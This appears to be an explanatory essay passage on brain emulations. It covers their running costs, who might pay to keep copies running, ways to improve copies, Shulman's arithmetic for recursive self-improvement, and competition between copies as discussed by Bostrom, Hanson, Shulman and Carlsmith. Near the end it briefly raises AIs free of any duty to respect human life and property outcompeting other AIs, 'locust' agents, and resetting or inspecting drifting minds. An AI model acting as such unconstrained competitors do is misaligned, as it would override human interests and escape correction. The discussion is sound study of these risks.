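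The most likely exception is work that customers want a human being to do. The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind, told Patel in *What remains scarce after AGI?* that human involvement is part of the value of some goods and services, and that these will stay scarce because humans are scarce. Copied humans are a poor fit for this market because some customers will not count software as a human being. If customers do accept copies, the humans they want will no longer be scarce, and competition will drive the copies' wages back down to the cost of hardware.

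### From $40,000 to $10

Hardly anyone keeps a dog because it earns its keep, and people might likewise run copies that earn nothing, if the price were low enough. If the cost of $40,000 an hour halves every two years, it reaches about $10 after twelve halvings:

$40,000 ÷ 2¹² ≈ $10

That takes 24 years. Slower progress delays it by decades:

| Time for the cost to halve | Years until $10 an hour | Date, counting from 2026 |
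|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 24 | 2050 |
| 4 years | 48 | 2074 |
| 8 years | 96 | 2122 |

Two years is probably optimistic, because the cost depends mostly on memory, and memory prices have fallen more slowly than computing prices since the early 2010s. Power use has to fall too. At 700 watts each, 20,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, which costs $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Reaching $10 an hour would require at least 140 times less electricity, as well as cheaper chips. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so it is physically possible to think with very little power, though simulating every synapse on a chip may never come close to that.

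Over centuries, even the slowest rate in the table is fast enough. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance of a human emulation by 2125. If the first one arrives that late, running it could cost about $10 an hour from the start.

At $10 an hour, running an emulation nonstop costs $87,600 a year. If that price stayed flat, running it forever would take an endowment of $2.9 million earning 3 percent a year above inflation. If the cost kept halving every two years, about $270,000 would be enough, which is less than many families' houses are worth.

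An emulation could also spend most of its time switched off. Running the schoolteacher for one four-hour afternoon a year would cost $40, but storing her in between would cost much more. Four petabytes in the cheapest cloud storage cost $48,000 a year in 2026, and if that price falls by 5 percent a year, the bill in 2050 will still be about $14,000.

A conversation with a behavioural replica already costs about as much as one with any other chatbot, so demand for a replica depends on whether anyone wants to talk to that particular person.

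### Buyers who want one particular person

**Families** are the main customers for replicas today, and their demand is the most certain to fade. The teacher's children would pay to hear her voice because they miss it, but her great-grandchildren may never have heard it. A thirty-year-old in 2230 would be about eight generations away from her, and she would be one of 256 ancestors in her generation who might interest them. But she could also have 256 descendants of that age if everyone had two children, and a small fee from each could keep her replica going. People already pay to learn about relatives they never met, and the family-history company Ancestry has more than three million subscribers.

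Descendants who are curious about an ancestor have little reason to pay for a closer likeness. The relatives who heard the ancestor's real laugh would notice if the copy's were wrong, but they die before later generations do. Once they are gone, the family might be content with the version it inherited, or might prefer one with better stories.

**Admirers of famous people** might pay for copies of people they never met. Audiences still pay to hear Mozart's music more than two centuries after his death. The owners of a dead singer's estate would also have a reason to keep improving a copy of the singer, since it could record new songs. In most of Europe, copyright in a person's letters and songs ends seventy years after their death, and rival firms could then use them to make their own copies of that person. One bankruptcy would then be much less likely to end all the copies. But only a tiny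 fraction of people are famous enough, and most fame fades within a lifetime or two. Copying could also make fame less valuable. Hanson expects celebrities to matter less to emulations, because it would be easy to meet one but hard to get them to remember you.

**States and churches** can keep paying for the dead for a very long time. The Russian state still looks after Lenin's body, more than a century after he died and 35 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2016 it budgeted 13 million roubles for this, about $200,000. Unlike his body, a digital copy of Lenin could talk, and it might denounce the government that paid for it. The copy of a saint might disagree with the current head of the church. States and churches therefore have good reason to keep a copy but restrict what it says, or to edit it until it agrees with them. Their support can also stop abruptly, as it did for the chantries.

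**Historians** would want copies more as the years pass and other witnesses die. They would get little from the teacher's replica, since they could read her emails themselves. An emulation would be far more valuable, because she would remember things that nobody wrote down, such as what her pupils were afraid of in 1985. At $10 an hour, ten hours of interviews would cost $100, which a graduate student could afford. An ordinary teacher might interest a historian as much as a president would, since presidents leave plenty of other evidence.

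Historians would want a copy to match the person as she was at death, so they would pay for better reconstructions from the original scan but object to almost any other change. If they started every interview from the same snapshot, the copy would never remember the previous one. Historians' demand could last for centuries but amount to only a few hours of running time per decade.

**Researchers who study human values** might use emulations to find out what people care about and how their views change when they have time to think. Demand for this would be weak in the near future, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from what people have written, and researchers can interview living people without destroying anyone's brain. The case gets stronger with time. If people's values in 2230 are very different, copies from 2030 would be among the few minds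 that still held the old ones and could answer new questions about them. But a study needs only a sample of perhaps a few thousand people, not everyone who ever died.

**People who want to continue** would pay before they die. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, left instructions for his body to be preserved and displayed, and University College London still exhibits his clothed skeleton. Demand from such people doesn't depend on anyone else remembering them, and each generation brings new customers. Only a few thousand people have signed up for brain preservation, but a working emulation would probably persuade many more. As long as new people keep buying, firms have a reason to maintain the hardware and software that older copies need.

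**Copies with their own money** are the buyers least likely to stop paying, because a copy that wants to go on living will pay to keep running for as long as it exists. It would also want repairs and improvements, and could choose them for itself. Alexander's review explains how little money a copy might need to keep running. Suppose running at normal speed costs $100 a year and the copy has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, it needs only 10 cents a year, which its savings provide at 1 percent interest. It would experience about one week every twenty years. Alexander also describes a harsher method, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and agree that all but one, chosen at random, will disappear at retirement.

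The slow method relies on Hanson's assumption that running costs fall in proportion to speed. They would not on 2026 chips, because a slow emulation takes up as much memory as a fast one. It could get much the same saving by running in short bursts and staying in storage the rest of the time, but it would have to pay for the storage. Hanson expects slow retirement to be cheap but risky. A copy that spends most of a century in storage can't do much about a war or a new law, and social instability would limit how long it could expect to last.

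A copy also needs a legal way to hold its money. No country lets software own property, so for now a copy would depend on a human trustee. South Dakota has allowed trusts that last forever since 1983, and the person who sets one up could make the trustee's fee conditional on the copy still running. The trustee would then have a reason to look after the copy even without having known the original.

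## How could a copy be improved, and how far?

A trustee with money to spend on the schoolteacher's copy in 2130 could run it on faster chips, which would require no new knowledge of the brain. The trustee might also make it cleverer by changing its simulated chemistry, but nobody in 2026 knows how to do that. Emulations have more room for improvement than replicas, because a replica can get no closer to its original than its archive allows.

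Hanson expects firms to scan people at the peak of their careers at first, and later to scan young people, who learn better. But most people die old. A copy of the teacher would start from an eighty-year-old brain, with whatever damage age and illness had done to it, so the most useful improvement might be to repair that damage.

### Faster hardware and ordinary learning

Engineers who can build an emulation already know enough about the brain to speed the emulation up. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a faster copy has the same thoughts sooner. That can still be very useful, since most people do better work with a week to think than with an hour.

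Estimates of the possible speed differ widely. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a limit of about five times with current chips and networks. The simulation has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all 20,000 or so chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the calculations alone take about 11. At ten times, they would have only 10 microseconds, too few even for the calculations. Engineers could probably exceed this limit with chips designed for the job, but Hanson's figure would leave a tenth of a microsecond per step, much less time than a message takes to cross the network and return.

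Ordinary learning requires the engineers to know more, because they must get the brain's rules for changing its connections right. They don't need to know where the brain stores what it learns. If the rules are right, the teacher's copy could do thirty years of physics study in six years by running at five times human speed.

Learning may have a limit, though. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he expects emulations to grow inflexible because minds, like software, get harder to adapt the more they have adapted to particular circumstances.

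Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, replied that Hanson had given no mechanism for this kind of rot. Lemire was still using Java programming tools that dated from 1998 or earlier, and repeated updates had made them more flexible. He granted that complex programs seem harder to change. But Java improved because programmers who understood it kept rewriting it, and nobody could do that for a brain they had copied without understanding. His example suggests that engineers could cure mental rigidity, but only once they knew a lot about its causes.

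It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from experience and how much from worn-out cells, because every old brain has both. An emulation would separate the two for the first time, since simulated cells don't wear out unless somebody programs them to. If wear causes most of the decline, emulations could keep learning for much longer than Hanson expects. The teacher's copy would still start with eighty years of wear. Engineers might one day make its synapses change as readily as a thirty-year-old's, but they couldn't restore memories she had lost before she died.

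### Reusing the best state

People work much better at some times than at others, and the owner of a copy can exploit this without knowing the cause. In Shulman's scheme, the owner regularly saves snapshots of the copy's state and finds the one from when it was working best. Whenever a short task comes up, the owner starts a new copy from that snapshot, lets it do the task, then deletes it to free the hardware for another. If the task requires background reading, one copy does the reading and the owner takes a new snapshot before the work begins.

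Shulman thinks using short-lived copies could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, because no copy would ever be tired, bored or asleep. Hanson expects short-lived copies to cut costs by a factor of two or three. He imagines an emulated plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and only one carries on to the next day, so the plumber remembers twenty years of working two hours a day.

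Restarting a copy from a state saved when it was performing at its best can raise its average performance to that level, but no higher. A tutoring firm could start every lesson with a teacher's copy as it was on one especially good morning. The copy would never learn from these lessons, and without notes it would meet every pupil as if for the first time. It would also have to be willing to be deleted several times a day.

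### Training a thousand copies

In Shulman's selection method, experimenters train many copies differently and build the next generation from those that do best. This could take a copy beyond its previous peak, and it requires a good test but no knowledge of the brain. Because the copies start out identical, any differences in their results must come from the teaching or from luck. Education researchers can't run trials like this on children, since no two children are the same.

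Luck can account for a lot of the difference. Suppose that experimenters train 1,000 copies and that the test scores follow a bell curve. On average, the best score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of scores fall within one of the mean.) But the winner may have had a good day or easy questions. Animal breeders face the same problem with prize cows, and they estimate the next generation's gain with a simple formula:

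gain = r × S

S is the winner's lead over the average, and r is the share of the variation that is lasting and can be passed on. If r is a fifth, the next generation gains

0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 0.65 standard deviations

The experimenters could train more copies, or test each copy several times and average the scores, so that much of the luck cancels out. The table assumes that luck on one test is independent of luck on the next.

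| Copies trained | Tests per copy | Average gain, in standard deviations of a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 1.45 |

Testing a thousand copies four times works slightly better than training a million copies and testing each one once.

The gains may still be small in absolute terms. If the standard deviation among the copies is only two or three points on a maths test, 0.65 standard deviations is one or two points. Ten generations would add up to 6.5 standard deviations if each one varied as much as the first. That is unlikely, because the experimenters will probably find the easiest improvements early. They will also get whatever the test rewards, so if they select for pupils' exam results, they may end up with a teacher who does nothing but drill.

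At $40,000 an hour per copy, training 1,000 copies for a year would cost about $350 billion. At $10 an hour it would cost $88 million, still far more than anyone would spend on one retired schoolteacher. But Shulman expects some of the methods to work on unrelated emulations, so the teacher's trustee could wait for a richer lineage to pay for the experiments, then use the methods that transfer. Methods that depend on the quirks of one mind would help only that mind's lineage, so the lineages that attract investment would pull further ahead.

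### Imitating drugs and genes

To simulate a drug, engineers need a model of the chemistry it acts on. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how neurons respond. A simulated antidepressant would have little to act on in such a model.

If engineers can add the chemistry, they will be able to do things that doctors can't, such as applying a drug to one small region for one hour and going back to the snapshot if it goes badly. Most trials would probably still fail, so engineers would damage a great many minds to get a few successes.

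The 2026 memo gives reasons to expect that improving a copy would be difficult, because small changes to the brain can alter how a person thinks and feels. Benzodiazepines, which are common sedatives, make it harder to form memories. SSRIs, which are common antidepressants, change how people process emotions. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, some patients lose large amounts of brain tissue and can still think and speak. The memo infers that a copy with slightly wrong rules of learning would be like someone on long-term medication, recognisable but with a somewhat different personality and emotional reactions. Making a person much cleverer would be a far larger change than a slight error in those rules.

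This is good evidence that small chemical changes can alter a personality. It is weaker evidence that they can't raise ability, because ordinary drugs reach many parts of the body at once and their makers usually designed them to treat illness. But no drug yet makes healthy people much cleverer, even though many students would buy one.

Genetic changes would be harder to imitate than drugs. Thousands of gene variants affect intelligence, each only slightly, and many of them act while the brain is growing. Editing a gene in the model of an eighty-year-old's brain would not give it the structure it would have developed had the gene been different from the start. Engineers would have to simulate the brain's development from the beginning, and the result would be more like a cleverer sister of the teacher, with none of her memories.

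### Adding AI and joining minds

AI modules could give a copy new abilities without anyone working out how the brain produces its own. The copy could consult an AI on a virtual screen, as people already do on real ones. Engineers could also feed the AI's output directly into the copy's simulated neurons. Hanson remarked in 1994 that the brain evolved in a similar way, mostly by adding new modules around old systems that stayed the same.

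To make a direct connection, engineers need to know what signals the neighbouring brain regions send and receive. They may not need to know this very precisely, because brains adapt. A cochlear implant replaces thousands of sensory cells in the ear with about twenty electrodes, and many users learn to understand speech through it within months.

Replacing an existing part of the brain is riskier than adding a new one, because a region may do several jobs and the engineers may know about only some of them. If they replaced the teacher's memory for facts with a perfect database, they might also remove the stories she used to remember those facts. An added module can also contribute less than it appears to. If the module answers every physics question, the copy may know no more physics than someone who looks up the answers on a phone.

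Joining minds probably requires the most knowledge. *Coalescing Minds* (Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, 2012) starts from an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, the halves can act partly independently, and one may not know what the other has seen. If cutting a connection can partly divide a mind, adding one might join two minds. A weak connection might only improve communication, while a strong one might merge the minds completely.

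Sotala and Valpola suggest connecting two brains through an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work together. Translating between the brains would be difficult because, unlike the two halves of one brain, which develop together, two adults have spent decades forming their own patterns of activity. The pattern that represents a grandmother in one brain may mean nothing in the other.

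Recent copies of the same original would be easier to join, because their patterns would still largely match. Hanson expects emulations to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. It might even be possible to combine what two copies have learned. Suppose that one copy of the teacher spends ten years on physics while another spends them on Chinese. If w₀ is the set of connection strengths they started with, and Δp and Δc are the changes that each has gone through, engineers could try

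w = w₀ + Δp + Δc

AI engineers already combine language models this way when the models share a starting point, and it often works. It can fail when both sets of changes affect the same connections, and ten years of life would change many connections. If engineers solved this, a thousand copies could each live for one year, and a merged copy could have a thousand years of experience before any one brain had time to grow rigid.

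### Large gains or small ones

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He does not think emulation is extendible by itself, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only more like the original person. But he thinks that faster hardware, large clusters of emulations and changes to the emulated brains could all help take intelligence beyond the human level.

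One objection is that the human brain may be at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers answers that minds can vary in so many ways that at least one small change would probably be an improvement, and that designers can also make large changes to reach a different design.

The number of possible changes also makes improvements harder to find, because experimenters could never test them all and most would do harm. Redesigning the brain, rather than making small changes to it, would require engineers to understand how it works, which they would not need to do to emulate it.

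Hanson's much smaller gains come mostly from an assumption. In his talk, he treats emulations as black boxes that people can switch on and off, copy, erase, and run faster or slower, but can't edit, for example by combining one person's music with another's memory of a Christmas holiday. He introduces this as a simplifying assumption, and his book allows only "a limited set of tweaks". His scenario may last a year or two before something else replaces it. Assuming that people still won't understand the brain is reasonable two years after they learn to copy one, but much less reasonable after two centuries.

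Without understanding how the brain works, people could probably get a few times more output from a copy by reusing its good states, and perhaps bring it near the top of the human range in skills that are easy to test. Much larger improvements would probably require that understanding.

### Copies that improve the next copies

If a copy became good enough at engineering brains, it could improve the next copy, which could improve the one after that. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post by Shulman on Overcoming Bias, sets out the arithmetic for a project that uses emulated researchers to make emulations more efficient. Let s be the project's knowledge, measured in researcher-years of work so far, h its hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

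ds/dt = h × e(s)

The outcome depends on how quickly efficiency rises with knowledge. Suppose that e is proportional to sᵃ:

- **If a = 1**, knowledge doubles at regular intervals.
- **If a = 0.5**, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress gets slower and slower.
- **If a = 1.5**, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into 3.4 years. In reality, the researchers would run into physical limits first.

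Nobody knows how fast copies would improve, and the rate would probably fall over time. Robin Hanson expects that engineers would easily make emulations hundreds or thousands of times more efficient at first, but that further gains would quickly become hard to find.

Shulman thought that a large stock of hardware could still lead to explosive progress. He reasoned that a few thousand human engineers would have been making good progress before the first useful emulation, so many millions of emulated engineers should make much more. He imagined a government handing over a large fraction of the country's server farms. But emulations now seem to need far more computing power than he supposed. By the memo's estimate, the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 are equivalent to about 40 million H100s, enough to run only 2,000 emulations.

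The equation also accounts only for cheaper researchers. Chalmers' argument about cleverer ones relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence proportionately increases the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to this. If one generation gains 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

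Testing whether each generation stays sane would also slow the process, but a project that skipped the tests could build its next generation from an unstable mind.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people might forbid the work, or the improved minds might not want successors. He adds that the abilities that can be used to improve themselves may not be the ones people care about. Successive copies could keep getting better at programming without becoming wiser, happier or better at teaching children to read.

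### When AI does the research

AI will probably do this research instead of the copies, because it is so much cheaper to run. If so, the teacher's copy would not need to be good at engineering brains. Chalmers considers a future in which AI surpasses humans by some other route and then enhances emulated people, perhaps because its designers made it value doing so. In that case, whether anyone improves the copy would depend mainly on whether somebody wants it improved.

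AI could also supply the understanding that Hanson assumes people won't have. Once there is one good emulation, researchers can record every simulated neuron at every step, then run the same moment a million times with a different connection changed each time, which no laboratory can do with a living brain. Discovering new facts about the brain's chemistry would still mean waiting for real cells to grow. Experiments on the emulation would need only computing time, though they would cost a lot because the memo's emulations are expensive.

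Someone who only wanted a capable mind would then do better to use an AI than to start from the teacher's snapshot. But making an improved version of her in particular would require the snapshot, because the memories in it exist nowhere else, except perhaps in the raw scan.

Her trustee would still have to choose between improving the latest version and starting again from the snapshot with better methods. Damage can build up from version to version. If each round of changes has a 1 percent chance of doing harm that the tests miss, a hundred rounds have a 63 percent chance of doing such harm at least once. Starting again removes the damage but loses everything the copy has learned and every relationship it has formed since it first ran.

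With some extra storage, the trustee could keep both the improved copy and the earlier version. The improved copy would carry on with its life, and now and then someone could run the earlier version for an afternoon and ask what it thought of the changes.

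## Would competition between copies leave minds that are still human?

The teacher's trustee can keep an old version of her for comparison because she lives on an endowment and has no rivals. A copy that has to outbid others for its hardware may not get to choose which changes to accept. If copies that give up their hobbies, their rest or parts of their thinking can work for less, they will get more hardware and multiply, even if they all regret the change. After a few centuries, most minds might descend from humans without resembling them much.

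### Bostrom's argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how this could happen. His argument has five steps:

1. **Uploads copy themselves.** As with Hanson's lawyer, a few who are willing can soon outnumber the many who aren't.
2. **Growth outruns resources.** Sooner or later the copies compete for limited hardware, and most earn little more than they cost to run.
3. **Mental functions go on sale.** Engineers learn to separate out parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and to connect them to other minds.
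4. **The buyers win.** An upload can hire modules to do its sums, phrase its sentences and eventually manage its private life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans: they may enjoy it, but they get less done.
5. **Human-type minds lose their niche.** The most efficient arrangement might be single modules, or vast colonies of them, with no place for anything organised like a person.

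Bostrom calls the uploads in this scenario "mindless outsourcers". He fears that the modules and colonies might not be conscious. If they aren't, a brilliant and productive society could contain nobody who enjoyed living in it.

The first two steps require little more than cheap copying. The third is harder because engineers would have to understand a brain well enough to remove a working part. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulations inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, so they would keep mostly the same desires even after they stopped being useful. Programmers can rarely delete one function from tangled code without breaking others. Early emulations might therefore stay human because nobody knew how to make them anything else, but this would become less likely as engineers learned more.

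Bostrom concedes that the fifth step could fail. A mathematics module may have to fit the language module it works with, and both may have to fit whatever makes the decisions. In that case, bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could be the most efficient. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds evolved under limits that uploads would not share, such as being unable to copy a skill from one head to another.

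AI offers some evidence that Bostrom did not have in 2004. The leading systems are large general models, which suggests that many abilities do work better together in one network than as separate products. But those models also use calculators and search engines when these take less computation, and their mix of abilities is very different from a human's, covering thousands of subjects but not hunger or balance. So minds that combine many abilities may well survive competition, but that is only a slight reason to expect that human minds would.

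Competition has already changed human life in ways that hardly anyone would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone else had to move away, die or take up farming.

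Assadi also explains why modern experience might make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than dirtier and more dangerous fossil fuels. They can do this partly because they are rich. Technology also changes so fast that no set of practices stays the best for long enough to displace the others. If growth and invention slow down, competition will have more time to eliminate weaker practices.

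### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds are still conscious but no longer do the things that people do for their own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love and playing games. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and have children. A good joke, for instance, shows a possible friend or partner that the joker is clever, because it is hard to fake. If an employer can test a copy's abilities directly, the copy has less need to be funny, and endless dull work might pay best.

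The workers would not necessarily be miserable. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted on a blog as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns readers against projecting their own feelings onto an emulation that works constantly and never sees its family. How people feel at work today is a somewhat better guide. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to the same chapter, lists other points from the book, including that employers would probably select people who like working and that copies would be free of some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. It is less clear whether happiness makes people work harder. If it doesn't, competition gives no reason to expect the happiness to last.

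Even the cheerful version would be a large loss by most people's standards. A copy of the teacher that wanted only to mark essays might be content, but it would care about almost nothing she cared about.

### Two meanings of "outcompeted"

Bostrom points out that a type of mind can be outcompeted in two senses. It may become an ever smaller share of the total, or its numbers may fall, perhaps to zero.

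Suppose that a million copies keep their human pleasures and increase by 1 percent a year, while another million give them up and increase by 2 percent. With continuous growth, the slower group multiplies by e^(0.01t) in t years and the faster group by e^(0.02t). After a thousand years, that is

e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times and e²⁰ ≈ 485 million times

The slower group's share of the total is then

1 ÷ (1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.0045%

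The slower group now has 22 billion members, more than twice the number of people alive in 2026. That could delight someone who only wants human minds to go on existing, but not someone who cares what most minds are like or which minds make the decisions.

Hardware can't grow 485-million-fold under every set of physical limits, so now suppose that there is room for only 2 billion copies, and that the faster group keeps its advantage in the contest for that room:

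| Years | Slower group's share | Its size with unlimited hardware | Its size with room for 2 billion in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 200 | 12% | 7.4 million | 7.4 million |
| 400 | 1.8% | 55 million | 36 million |
| 700 | 0.09% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 22 billion | 91,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 485 trillion | 4 |

The slower group grows for almost four centuries in both cases, so an observer in its fourth century might easily conclude that it was safe. Once the hardware runs out, the group loses members whenever its share falls, and the last one disappears after about 2,140 years.

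The last column assumes that hardware always passes to whoever can use it to make more copies. Secure property rights could prevent that. If the slower group owned enough machines to run 36 million copies, and no one could seize them or tax them away, it could keep running that many forever.

How a copy spends its money matters as well. Take a copy that costs $87,600 a year to run, at the $10 an hour that emulations might eventually reach, and that has $8.76 million invested at 2 percent above inflation. In the first year it spends 1 percent of its wealth on staying alive, so it seems to be in the same position as the slower group. But it doesn't need to spend more as it gets richer. If it always spends $87,600, its wealth in millions of dollars after t years is

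W(t) = 4.38 + 4.38e^(0.02t)

A rival that started with the same sum and spent nothing would have 8.76e^(0.02t), so the copy always has more than half as much as its rival. Its share would fall towards zero only if it kept spending a fixed percentage, for example by making more copies of itself as its income rose. But this result depends on growth, and if returns fell to zero, the copy would run out of money in a hundred years.

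### Groups that accept deletion

Shulman thinks competition would favour copies willing to let their owner delete them for the good of the group. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

Suppose hardware costs $10 an hour and a superorganism gets twice as much done per hour by constantly replacing tired copies with fresh ones. It can sell an ordinary hour's work for $5 and still cover its costs. Buyers won't pay more for the same work from a copy that refuses to die, so that copy also earns $5 an hour and can no longer afford its hardware. If wages had already fallen to running costs, even a small advantage would be enough to price such copies out of the market.

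A superorganism would also find it easier to profit from improvements. A firm that spends heavily on training a better worker risks piracy, and risks the worker making so many copies of itself that its wage collapses. Shulman argues that copies with the same loyalties could agree to limit their numbers without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

His most alarming example is a war between two powers, either of which can destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation. Striking would be a catastrophe for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could regard the loss as ordinary deletion on a larger scale. It could replace its lost members by doubling its population three or four times as it built new hardware.

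Shulman doesn't think the members would have to be fanatics. Some people already believe that losing one copy while a nearly identical one carries on is no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for her country might do so many times if another copy could always continue her life. Someone who makes two copies of herself and cares equally about both has a reason to want them to care equally about each other.

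Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that living things and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The cells in a brain work together better than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy to achieve and as useful as Shulman supposes, we would expect more of them on large scales. Hanson suspects they are hard to achieve, because a mind's values may not be stored in one place where somebody can check them. The parts of a large system may also diverge in their values as they adapt to different conditions.

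He also doubted the plan of running endless brief copies of a single version. If one copy learns to negotiate and another learns to design bridges, there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A single version that is best on average could be worse at every job than a specialist in that job. And evolution has already adapted people to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

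Hanson argued that most of the gains Shulman describes are available through property, contracts and trade. A copy could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Farmers lived under a similar rule for thousands of years, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved.

This is a good reply to the idea that superorganisms would grow until one of them ran the world, but it does less to show that the winners would be ordinary people. Hanson's arrangement favours copies that calmly accept the end of their lives when the money runs out, and he grants there would be some selection for them. On this point, he and Shulman disagree mostly about how strong that selection would be.

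### When the main rival is AI

Both men were thinking about a world where emulations compete mainly with each other. If AI does most of the work, each part of the argument changes.

Because AI is so much cheaper to run than emulations, it might push wages below an emulation's running costs before there are enough emulations to compete with one another.

Outsourcing would be easier than Bostrom imagined, because the modules for sale would be AI products and nobody would have to extract them from other people's minds. But outsourcing wouldn't save the emulation's job. Once AI handled its arithmetic, writing and decisions, its employer would still be paying for 20,000 chips to run a human brain that contributed very little. The employer could save money by using the AI alone. Human-type minds would then lose their place in the economy all at once, without first evolving into something else.

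Willingness to be deleted would give an emulation no advantage over AI either. AI companies already start thousands of identical instances of a model and end each one when its task is done, and their customers expect this. A superorganism would have to train or select people to accept being deleted.

So AI would probably destroy the market for emulated labour but also relieve the pressure on the remaining copies to work efficiently. Copies that live on an endowment, or on fees from descendants and historians, would only have to stay affordable and keep their supporters interested. Supporters who preferred pleasant company to accuracy could change a lineage a great deal over the centuries, much as breeders turned wolves into pugs mainly because people liked the result. Among copies that own their money, those still running after five hundred years would mostly be thrifty and keen to continue.

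In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are meant to protect. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't have to be good at fighting, and neither do the children. Similarly, human labour could become worthless while AI systems earned money and defended property for humans or their copies. A copy could then spend its days gardening, and its survival would depend on how capable and loyal its AI agents were.

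Carlsmith calls one version of this hope the strategy-stealing assumption, after an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that a decent competitor can gain resources in whatever way a ruthless one does, then use them for something better. A lineage of copies that loves music could work without pause for two centuries and then enjoy its concerts, but the danger is that it might no longer want them after working for so long.

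The assumption could also fail if decent agents refuse to lie or cause suffering, or if they have fragile dependants to protect. Carlsmith worries most about agents he compares to locusts, which want only to grow and consume. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose would find that too wasteful to imitate.

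Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, makes a similar point about AI with an analogy from biology. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material into a test tube with everything it needed for copying, then repeatedly moved some of the product to a fresh tube. Faster-copying strands took over, and within 74 transfers they had lost more than four-fifths of their length, since they no longer needed the genes for infecting a cell. Sotala suggests that AIs free of any duty to respect human life and property might likewise outcompete AIs that have one. The experiment shows how quickly competition can remove whatever doesn't help with copying, but the analogy leaves out a good deal, including law enforcement.

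A world of locusts might not be as empty as it sounds. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind that models itself and the world that well would be conscious. He is more doubtful that competition would preserve pleasure, or kindness to the weak. Even if such a mind were conscious in its own way, that would be no reason to expect it to be human.

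### Resets, checks and treaties

Digital minds can drift from their values faster than any biological species, but their owners can also undo the drift. Suppose that a year's experience moves a copy's values by a random amount, typically σ, and that competition pushes them a further distance δ in the same direction every year. After n years,

random drift ≈ σ√n and competitive drift = nδ

If σ is 1 and δ is 0.5, the random part is larger after one year. After a hundred years, the random part is about 10 and the competitive part is 50. An owner who restarts the copy from its original snapshot every January limits both parts to what builds up in one year. The owner can also test the copy's behavior in staged situations or inspect its software for changes.

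A reset also erases what the copy has learned, so an owner who resets copies will fall behind rivals who don't. Owners can therefore keep using resets in the long run only if something else limits the competition. Assadi identifies three conditions that could do this: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or an advantage for defenders strong enough to let each group ignore what its neighbours do. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should therefore put the chance that competition decides the future at 12.5 percent or more. Assadi doesn't recommend a figure, but dismissing the danger requires a lot of confidence in at least one of the three conditions.

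Coordination works best when everyone would prefer the same restraint. Two lineages that enjoy music, and each fear the other will give it up to get ahead, could agree to keep it, but a lineage that only wants to multiply has no reason to make such an agreement.

Copies might also be unusually good at enforcing agreements. Shulman imagines two powers, each run by copies from its own lineage, that want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. They could send inspection teams containing copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program that everyone could examine, and could send only short public messages, which would leave no room for hidden codes. Afterwards the two powers would return the inspectors to their saved states, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. If more powers joined, the result could be a singleton, the remedy Bostrom proposed in 2004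 for unwanted evolution.

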